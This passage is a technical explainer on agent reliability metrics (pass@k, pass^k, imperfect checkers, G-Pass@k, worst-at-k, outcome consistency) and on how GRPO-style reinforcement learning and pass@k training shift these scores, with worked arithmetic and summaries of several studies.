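With a reliable checker, a high pass@k can produce a high pass^k. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.6 on a task, and a larger system lets it try up to four times, using a perfect checker to return the first correct result. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.4^4, or 97.4%.

The customer sees only the final result, so the four tries count as a single attempt by the larger system. That system's pass^4 is 0.974^4, or about 90%, compared with 13% for the agent alone. The agent makes 1.6 tries on average. In the 2.6% of cases where all four tries fail, the checker detects the failure, and the system can hand the task to a person.

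A company that needs every customer's case to go well may have good reason to look at its agent's pass@k. But it must keep failed attempts from having any effect, for instance by running each attempt on a copy of the database and saving only the accepted changes. It also can't make the customer repeat a conversation four times.

Retries help only if the agent sometimes succeeds, so they would do nothing for system A.

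### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most checkers are imperfect. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a share a of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On each try, the chance of an accepted right answer is p and the chance of an accepted wrong answer is a(1 − p). The final answer is therefore right with probability:

p / (p + a(1 − p))

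If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, the final answer is right 88% of the time when p is 0.6 but only 36% of the time when p is 0.1. When p is 0.1, 90% of the agent's answers are wrong, so the checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones. More tries raise the chance that the system returns an answer but don't make that answer more likely to be right.

Serving four customers in a row correctly is even harder. With p = 0.6 and this checker, the larger system's pass^4 is 61%. Reaching 90% would require a checker that accepts at most 4% of wrong answers, or at most 0.3% if p were 0.1, so weaker agents need much better checkers.

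In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched it with any number of retries.

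They also calculated how many tries were best if a correct program earned one point and an accepted wrong program lost several. With a four-point penalty, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all.

The best number is small because tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones tend to finish early, so a task that still has no accepted answer after several tries is probably hard. As an illustration, suppose that the agent has a success rate of 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half, and that the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers:

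| First accepted answer comes on | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| try 1 | 73% |
| try 2 | 63% |
| try 3 | 53% |
| try 4 | 45% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent should stop after three tries, even if the attempts use no resources.

The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, although the formula doesn't depend on their age. The best number of tries varied a good deal between model families. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more tries, so many more tries could be worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor unit tests.

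Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes the tests. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote successful tests only about half of the time, which suggests that even strong models can be unreliable checkers. But that study didn't use the tests to choose among repeated attempts.

An agent's own confidence can also serve as a rough checker. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured how often a success had a higher rating than a failure. Recent models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones. Confidence ratings may therefore help little with open-ended research, where answers are already hard to check.

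### Scores between the two extremes

Some uses can tolerate a few failures but not many. For such cases, *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. With k = 16 and τ = 0.75, for example, at least 12 of the 16 attempts must succeed. When τ is close to zero, one success is enough and the score equals pass@k, while at τ = 1 it equals pass^k.

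To estimate the score from n attempts with c successes, an evaluator again counts groups of k attempts. The number of groups with exactly j successes is C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j). The estimate is the sum of these counts over every j that meets the threshold, divided by C(n, k).

For systems A and B, arithmetic gives these scores at k = 4:

| Successes required | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 (pass@4) | 0.60 | 0.974 |
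| at least 2 | 0.60 | 0.821 |
| at least 3 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| all 4 (pass^4) | 0.60 | 0.130 |

B is better for a use that needs two successes in four, and A is better for one that needs three.

Liu and colleagues tested models on difficult mathematics problems, with 48 attempts at each. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include a similar reversal:

| Model | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
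|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B is 8 points ahead of Mistral-Large when half of the attempts must succeed and 4 points behind when all of them must. Liu and colleagues also average the score over thresholds above one half, which they call mG-Pass@k. Qwen2.5-72B leads on this average by 37.8% to 36.4%, so the average doesn't show that it falls behind when every attempt must succeed. A developer who knows how many failures are tolerable will learn more from the score at that threshold than from the average.

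Majority voting uses several attempts without a checker. The system answers the same question k times and returns the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers and the success rate is 0.6, five votes give the right answer 68% of the time and 101 votes about 98% of the time. But if the success rate is 0.4, the same numbers of votes give the right answer 32% and 2% of the time. Voting makes the system more consistent on every question, including those it usually gets wrong.

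When many answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered. Voting doesn't work when no two answers are the same, as with essays or long programs. Stroebl and colleagues also cite evidence from other studies that voting can lower performance on hard tasks and that its gains level off quickly.

Worst-at-k extends pass^k to answers that receive a grade instead of a pass or fail. The evaluator collects k answers to each question, takes the lowest grade for each, and averages those lowest grades over the questions. If four answers to a medical question receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their average is 0.7 but their worst-at-4 is 0.3. When every grade is either 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

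OpenAI uses this score in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded with criteria written by physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance is a third lower. The size of this drop depends on k, because the lowest of many grades tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Still, the drop suggests that a patient who asks only once could get an answer much worse than average.

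### Separating consistency from ability

The main objection to pass^k is that it mixes ability with consistency. An agent can score low because it lacks a skill or because it can do the task but not reliably, and these problems need different fixes.

Rabanser and colleagues, whose study first circulated in February 2026, measure consistency separately. Their outcome consistency for one task is:

(2p − 1)²

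They calculate it with the observed success rate in place of p and average it over the tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A's outcome consistency is therefore 1, and B's is 0.04. Readers found a mistake in the formula in an early version of the paper, and the conference version corrects it.

Expanding the square shows that outcome consistency is closely related to pass^2:

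outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2)

It therefore adds no information for an evaluator who already has both scores, but it is easier to read as a measure of consistency.

Outcome consistency also doesn't fully separate consistency from ability. By Jensen's inequality, an agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, while one that succeeds on 50% can score anywhere from 0 to 1. Using the observed success rate also biases the score upward. With five attempts per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.20 on average, when the true value is 0.

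The conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, across 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model supported it, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, an overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. This trend is weak evidence about repeated success, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The rest covers things like how much an agent's costs vary, how it handles rewording, and how well it judges its own work.

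In June 2026, Princeton's *Key Findings*, on the study's online dashboard, still described a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all models. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that a more accurate agent can be less consistent. One agent completed 32.1% of attempts and had an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another completed 78.5% and had 0.50. The weaker agent is more consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

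Two other agents on that page completed 59.2% and 65.4% of attempts, with outcome consistencies of 0.65 and 0.31. Corrected for the bias, these figures imply a pass^2 of about 48% for the first and 44% for the second. The less accurate agent was slightly more likely to complete the same task twice, although a gap this small on 26 tasks could easily be due to chance.

One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent will be consistent anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. They also agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use.

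Pass^k combines ability and consistency in one score. This is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, because an agent that always fails is useless however consistent it is. A developer trying to improve the agent is better off looking at the two separately.

### How bad a failure is

Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures how much harm a failure does. Suppose two customer service agents each succeed on 95% of attempts at every task. When the first fails, it hands the customer to a colleague, and when the second fails, it refunds the wrong amount. Both have a pass^8 of 66%, but most companies would much prefer the first.

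Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the τ-bench conversations for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The model rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. To get the safety score, they multiplied the chance of a violation by the average weight of violations and subtracted the result from one. The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

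An average like this can still hide rare, severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of conversations gets a safety score of 0.975, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 2.5%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, and recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint on deployment.

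## What does ordinary reinforcement learning do to the two scores?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes a model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes complete. This raises pass@1, and it raises pass^k if enough tasks get close to a 100% success rate. Researchers disagree about pass@k at large k. In mathematics, trained models have scored lower than the models they started from, while in two 2026 studies of agents they scored higher.

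### From a group of attempts to an update

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common RLVR algorithm. It dates from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and became well known through the model DeepSeek-R1, as Mroueh (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. One round of training has four steps:

1. The current model makes a group of G attempts, often eight, at each task in a batch.
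2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

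Many versions also limit how much one round of training can change an attempt's probability, and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version.

If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each failure has −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

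| Successes in 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Mroueh shows that when the success rate is p, a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer result therefore has the larger effect per attempt.

### What training maximises

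Many training algorithms weight attempts differently but maximise the same kind of average. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that each one maximises the average of h(p) over tasks, where p is a task's success rate and h is some increasing function. The slope h′(p) determines how much weight training gives to improving a task. If the slope is 3 on one task and 1 on another, a small gain in p on the first is worth three times as much as the same gain on the second.

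The simplest goal is the expected reward, which is the success rate p. So h(p) = p, and its slope is 1 for every task.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If the group's average and standard deviation matched the true values exactly, GRPO's slope would be:

h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

This is the slope of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. It equals 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Rejection sampling trains only on successful attempts. In its ideal form it maximises log p, whose slope is 1/p, so it gives difficult tasks much more weight than tasks the model already solves almost every time. Objectives built from pass@k or pass^k can be described in the same way, each with its own slope.

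Progress can be slow even where the slope is steep, because p is usually hard to move when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). A small change in the parameter then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Under plain expected reward, the gradient for this parameter is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Under ideal GRPO it is about 5 times larger, so difficult tasks still get a smaller gradient than medium ones.

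Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. With one task, the same solution maximises every increasing h, and a flexible enough model would reach p = 1 on every task whichever h it was trained to maximise. They compare arguments about GRPO's objective to arguments about which of two common error measures is better for training a classifier, and see no reason to prefer any h to plain expected reward. In practice, though, models have limited capacity and training stops early, so the slope of h can affect which tasks improve.

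### Groups that produce no update

If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that group. The chance that a group contains both results, and so produces an update, is the gap between the two scores at k = G:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G = pass@G − pass^G

The table gives this chance for groups of eight. It also compares GRPO's ideal slope with its average slope in groups of eight, calculated from a formula by Okonkwo and colleagues.

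| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Mixed | Ideal slope | Slope with G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | almost 0% | 8% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | almost 0% | 66% | 34% | 4.6 | 2.5 |

With groups of eight, GRPO's slope never gets far above 2.6, so the algorithm behaves much more like plain expected reward than the ideal formula suggests. In the one-parameter example, it pushes 18 times harder at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01, compared with 5 times under the ideal formula.

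Training for reliability has the same problem as training on very hard tasks, which is that few groups contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.99, an agent still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so its pass^100 can improve a lot. But only 8% of groups of eight include a failure. The average update doesn't disappear, because each rare failure has a large negative advantage, but it takes about 100 attempts to get one group with a failure in it.

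Okonkwo and colleagues estimate that in about half the groups in a randomly chosen batch, every attempt has the same result, and the share grows as the model improves. Some developers generate extra groups and discard the uniform ones, which can double or triple the number of attempts per round.

### Sharpening

Sharpening is training that concentrates a model's probability on answers it already tends to give. Mroueh's analysis of GRPO gives an exact version of it. He assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model for its objective, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then change as follows:

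new odds = original odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

Here p is the success rate after the previous round, and the formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The multiplier is always above 1, and Mroueh proves that the success rate settles above its original value. With an original rate of 10% and β = 1, for example, it settles at about 45%.

In this idealised version, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a task by the same factor, and the probability of every wrong answer by a smaller factor. An answer that the original model would never give still has zero probability. The success rate rises on every task that the model could sometimes solve, so pass@k and pass^k both rise for every k. If pass@k falls after real training, something that the idealisation leaves out must have caused it.

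Real training moves in small steps, which raise the scores of common correct answers more than those of rare ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.02, and each answer has its own adjustable score. A small step towards higher expected reward raises the first answer's score 20 times as much as the second's. GRPO divides both changes by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. The model becomes more likely to succeed, but it relies more and more on one correct answer.

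Tasks also share parameters, so a change that helps on one can hurt on another. Suppose training raises the success rate on one task from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers it on a second from 0.02 to 0. The averages over the two tasks are:

| | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | almost 0% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40% | 8% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt and succeeds somewhat more consistently across repeated attempts. With 256 attempts, however, the original model will almost certainly solve both tasks, while the trained one can solve only the first.

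### Does training add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) started the main dispute. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 paper compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, the same models before this training. The trained models had higher pass@k when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The pattern held across six training algorithms and several families of models with at least 7 billion parameters.

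This looks like the two-task example on a larger scale. Training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but seems to have stopped them from solving some problems they had solved only rarely. Less random output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

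How much the lost successes matter depends on how the model got them. A base model that reaches a short numerical answer once in several hundred attempts may have guessed it, as Dragoi and colleagues found with a small model on probability problems.

Researchers have also disputed the conclusion itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer training can expand the range of problems a model solves. It also cites work that attributes such gains to new combinations of skills the model already had.

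### Tests on a search agent

Agents might gain more from training than models that answer in one go, because an agent can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their score, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of interaction per attempt. The limit separates the effect of more attempts from the effect of more rounds, because some tasks need a second step and can't be completed by any number of one-step attempts.

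They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small set of paragraphs. They then tested the model on three sets of 100 problems. The first set contained "bridge" questions, such as "What is the nationality of this film's director?", where the model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. The second contained comparison questions, where the two searches don't depend on each other, and the third contained mathematics problems, which the model had to solve without a search tool.

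On the bridge questions, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the agent abilities that the base model didn't have at any number of attempts.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 4-point lead comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the base model solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The base model may also be able to solve some of the questions it missed, since a model that answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

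Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as specific to questions that need connected searches, but those questions and the comparison questions each had five gains and one loss. Chance would produce a combined split as uneven as ten to two only about 4% of the time, so training probably did make some search questions easier to solve at least once. The mathematics problems had three gains and three losses.

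The agent's gains also look a lot like sharpening. Both models stopped benefiting from extra interaction after about two rounds, so the trained model hadn't learned to carry out longer searches. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, without adding much to them.

Pass@1 didn't rise on the bridge questions, which is the more surprising result for a study of RLVR because GRPO is designed to increase expected reward on single attempts. The small training set, which the agent went through ten times, may be the reason.

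Training on the same 200 questions had a different effect when the model imitated expert solutions instead of learning by trial and error. That model solved 73 bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts each, four fewer than the base model. It also used far fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per question compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO-trained one. Training on successes doesn't have to reduce variety, since GRPO slightly increased it in this experiment.

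### Recovering from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on four kinds of agent task and found clear gains in pass@8. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with each task's full turn limit and with a quarter of it.

| Task | Before, all turns | After, all turns | Before, quarter of turns | After, quarter of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid navigation game) | 58.5% | 78.0% | 34.0% | 31.9% |
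| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 56.8% | 66.5% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 37.8% | 45.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 40.8% | 49.4% | 29.8% | 27.0% |

With all the turns available, the trained model led on every task. With a quarter of them, it trailed on every task.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same situations from the middle of an attempt and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 43% of FrozenLake situations and 47% of programming situations. But right after a mistake, it chose better 66% of the time in FrozenLake and 67% in programming. Starting from the same mistakes, it completed 51% of the FrozenLake attempts, compared with 39% for the base model. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

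Zhu and colleagues interpret the gains in pass@8 as an expansion of what the model can do, but eight attempts are too few to show this. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, its pass@8 is 34%. Raising the success rate to 30% increases pass@8 to 94%, even though the model could already solve the task. Yue and colleagues' base models caught up with the RL-trained models only at much larger k.

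For long tasks, a new ability is also hard to distinguish from a more reliable old one. Suppose an agent has to recover from ten mistakes to complete a task. If it recovers from each with probability 0.5, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and has a pass@64 of 6%. If training raises the chance of each recovery to 0.75, its pass@64 rises to 98%. Somebody who tested both agents 64 times would probably conclude that training had added a new ability, even though the first agent could already do every part of the task.

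Better recovery doesn't help when a mistake is permanent, such as a refund to the wrong customer. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the number of turns during training, so the agent sometimes had few turns to correct mistakes. In tests with a quarter of the turns, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 from 31.5% to 45.5% on programming and from 31.9% to 40.8% on FrozenLake. Its scores with all the turns didn't fall.

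### Training for customer service and office work

Training has greatly raised pass@1 on the kinds of task that pass^k was designed for. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 20,000 tasks in simulated businesses whose databases reject changes that break the rules. A 32-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, then trained with a version of GRPO. Its success rate on τ²-bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%.

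Reinforcement learning and the imitation stage both contributed. The rewards also differed from those in ordinary RLVR. The agent earned credit for each change that brought the database closer to the correct final state and lost credit for breaking a rule, so its objective didn't depend on the success rate alone.

If both success rates are pass@1 scores on the same tasks, the bounds from Jensen's inequality imply that pass^3 rose from at most 41% to at least 50%. Pass@3 must also have risen, though possibly by less than a percentage point. For four or more attempts, the success rates alone don't guarantee a rise in either score.

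Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen models on Thinkingbox, the simulated companies behind their benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, moving it above GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. The gain was largest at the bank, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and smallest at the online shop, from 64.0% to 67.9%.

A 9-point gain in pass@1 isn't enough to tell how much pass^20 changed. If training had raised the success rate on 92 of the 507 tasks from 50% to 100%, pass@1 would have risen by 9 points and pass^20 by 18. If it had instead raised the rate on about 150 tasks from 30% to 60%, pass@1 would have risen by the same amount, but pass^20 would hardly have changed. Either was possible because, before training, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for most of the tasks.

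The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved from 5.7% to 13.3%, but the gains varied by company. The last column of the table shows the highest possible chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures, given the model's original success rate at each company.

| Company | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Mixed groups, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 19.9% | 41.9% | 83% |
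| Hotel chain | 4.7% | 15.4% | 32% |
| Consulting firm | 2.3% | 3.4% | 17% |
| Bank | 1.2% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Car insurer | 0.7% | 4.7% | 5% |

The two companies where the model already succeeded most often account for most of the improvement. We would expect this if the training tasks were about as hard as the test tasks, because GRPO gets few useful groups from tasks the model almost always fails. The car insurer is a partial exception, and skills learned at the other companies may have carried over to it. Davis and Recht similarly point out that RLVR in general can't get started unless the model already produces some correct answers.

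### Different ways of being right

Rath and colleagues argue that pass@k can't show whether training has preserved a model's variety, because it depends only on how often the model succeeds. If two models each solve a problem half the time, and one always uses the same method while the other uses ten, their pass@k is the same for every k. Pass^k also depends only on the success rate, so it has the same limitation.

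To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on primary-school mathematics problems with GRPO and, separately, with a form of rejection sampling in which the model made eight attempts at a problem and then learned to imitate the shortest correct one. They compared variety by counting how many of the three-word sequences in a model's correct solutions to a problem were distinct.

| | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
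|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 43.6% | 51.2% |

The models are practically tied on pass@8 and pass@32, but GRPO's correct solutions are 15% less varied. The gap was still 14% when all solutions were cut to the same length, so GRPO's longer solutions don't fully explain it.

This is good evidence that pass@k can miss a difference in variety, though the formula already shows that it can. It is weaker evidence about what GRPO does to mathematical reasoning, because the model was very small and two solutions can use different words for the same method. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed from the original. Other measures suggest that it removed some, since GRPO's output became less random during training, while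 rejection sampling's output became more random. Rath and colleagues note that another 2026 study found GRPO making larger models' output more random, so the effect may depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

On 100 harder problems, the original model scored higher than both trained models at every k from 1 to 16, although its lead over GRPO was small enough to be chance. GRPO beat rejection sampling at k = 1 and 2, but only because its score had fallen less. Without the original model's scores, GRPO's lead could easily have looked like an improvement.

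## What does training for pass@k reward?

Training for pass@k rewards a model for solving a task at least once in k attempts, even if the rest fail. It gives most weight to tasks the model rarely solves and little to tasks it already solves half the time. This has raised pass@k in most experiments. Pass@1 has often ended up lower than after ordinary training, though in some experiments it also rose.

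### How much each task counts

The slope of the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how much a small gain in a task's success rate p adds to its score:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

When k is 1, the slope is 1 for every task, so pass@1 training is ordinary training on expected reward. When k is 8, the slope is about 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. A small gain in success rate at p = 0.1 therefore raises pass@8 about 60 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5. The slope is above 1 only for success rates below about 26%, so pass@8 training gives more weight than ordinary training to tasks below that rate and less to tasks above it.

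*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains the falling slope as a trade-off. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so making one kind of answer more likely makes others less likely. At a success rate of 0.5, the chance that ten attempts all fail is below one in a thousand. Raising the success rate further adds almost nothing to pass@10, and the probability is more useful on other answers.

Pass@k training gives rare successes more weight, but it still does little for tasks that the model almost never solves. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the pass@8 gradient is largest for a task with a success rate of 11%, and about 44 times smaller for one with a success rate of 0.1%. If the model makes 16 attempts at the harder task, there is a 98% chance that they all fail, in which case it learns nothing from them.

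### Turning the score into rewards

The training algorithm has to estimate the slope from a limited number of attempts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a rule for n attempts at a task, where n is at least k:

- A correct attempt earns k/n.
- A wrong attempt earns k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a success.

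Wrong attempts can receive reward because pass@k credits every attempt in a group of k if any of them succeeds. With n = 8 attempts and k = 4, if only one attempt succeeds, it receives 0.5 and each wrong attempt receives 0.21. Giving every attempt the same reward has no effect on average, so only the difference of 0.29 favours the right answer. If six attempts succeed, any four of the eight must include a success, so right and wrong attempts both receive 0.5 and nothing favours the right answer.

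In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version of the rule with the same average effect. This version credits a successful attempt only for groups in which every other attempt fails.

Zhang and colleagues reached the same rule by another route. They object to what they call hitchhiking, in which a wrong answer gets a reward for being in the same group as a right one. Their method, risk-seeking policy optimization, therefore gives wrong attempts nothing. If c attempts succeed, each correct one gets a weight of:

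(k/n) × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

For pass-or-fail rewards, this is algebraically identical to the version that Walder and Karkhanis tested.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, start from GRPO instead. They give every possible group of k attempts a reward of 1 if it contains a success. They then normalize the group rewards the way GRPO normalizes rewards for single attempts, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each attempt gets the average normalized reward of the groups it belongs to.

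The table shows what a right and a wrong attempt earn under each rule, calculated from the formulas for n = 8 and k = 4.

| Successes in 8 | Basic rule: right / wrong | Sole-success rule and RSPO: right / wrong | Pass@k Training: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.29 / 0 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.06 / 0 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
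| 6 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. With k = 8 and very many attempts, the slope for Pass@k Training is 7.7 at p = 0.1 and 1.0 at p = 0.5, so a small gain in p raises the objective about 8 times as much on the harder task as on the easier one. For pass@8 itself, the ratio is 60. Pass@k Training therefore neglects moderately difficult tasks much less than optimizing pass@8 directly would.

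All three methods work better when n is well above k. If n equals k, the sole-success rule gives credit only when exactly one attempt in the batch succeeds. Zhang and colleagues recommend making at least 2k attempts per task.

### Varied attempts and long shots

Variety has no value of its own under pass@k, but it becomes valuable when the model doesn't know which approach will work.

Suppose a model can use two methods. The first solves 60% of problems and the second solves the other 40%, but the model can't predict which one a given problem needs. Pass@1 is highest when the model always uses the first method, which gives 60% on both pass@1 and pass@8. Pass@8 is highest when the model uses the first method on about 51% of attempts and the second on about 49%. This mix raises pass@8 to 99.6% but lowers pass@1 to 50%.

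Training for the best of k attempts can also favor riskier policies, for a similar reason. When rewards are grades rather than passes and failures, the equivalent of pass@k is max@k, the average of the best grade among k attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare a policy whose average reward is 6 with a riskier one whose average is 5. With two attempts, the better result averages 6 for the first policy and 7.5 for the second.

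Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a model that outputs a single number. The reward rises as the number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. As k increases, the best strategy is to aim closer to 1. More attempts then go over, but there is a better chance that at least one lands just below.

Language models also behave this way to some extent. When Chen, Qin and colleagues trained models to solve mazes, the models' wrong answers became no more varied under ordinary training, but under pass@k training the models learned to give different answers when unsure. On other puzzles, the randomness of the model's output fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed fairly high under pass@k training.

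Rewarding randomness directly is a poor substitute for rewarding pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis also trained models with a bonus for more random output, and on every test these models had a lower pass@16 than the ones trained for pass@8. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a large bonus for randomness could make training collapse.

### What happened to the scores

Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 16 attempts per task. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), short Python programs, and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, in which the model has to infer a rule from coloured grids. For the programs, the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the models trained on them were finally tested on HumanEval. The table compares ordinary training with training for k = 8, each averaged over three runs.

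| Model and test | pass@1: ordinary → k = 8 | pass@8: ordinary → k = 8 | pass@16: ordinary → k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | 37.1% → 42.6% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% → 48.6% | 55.4% → 59.0% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7% → 35.8% | 55.1% → 65.6% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
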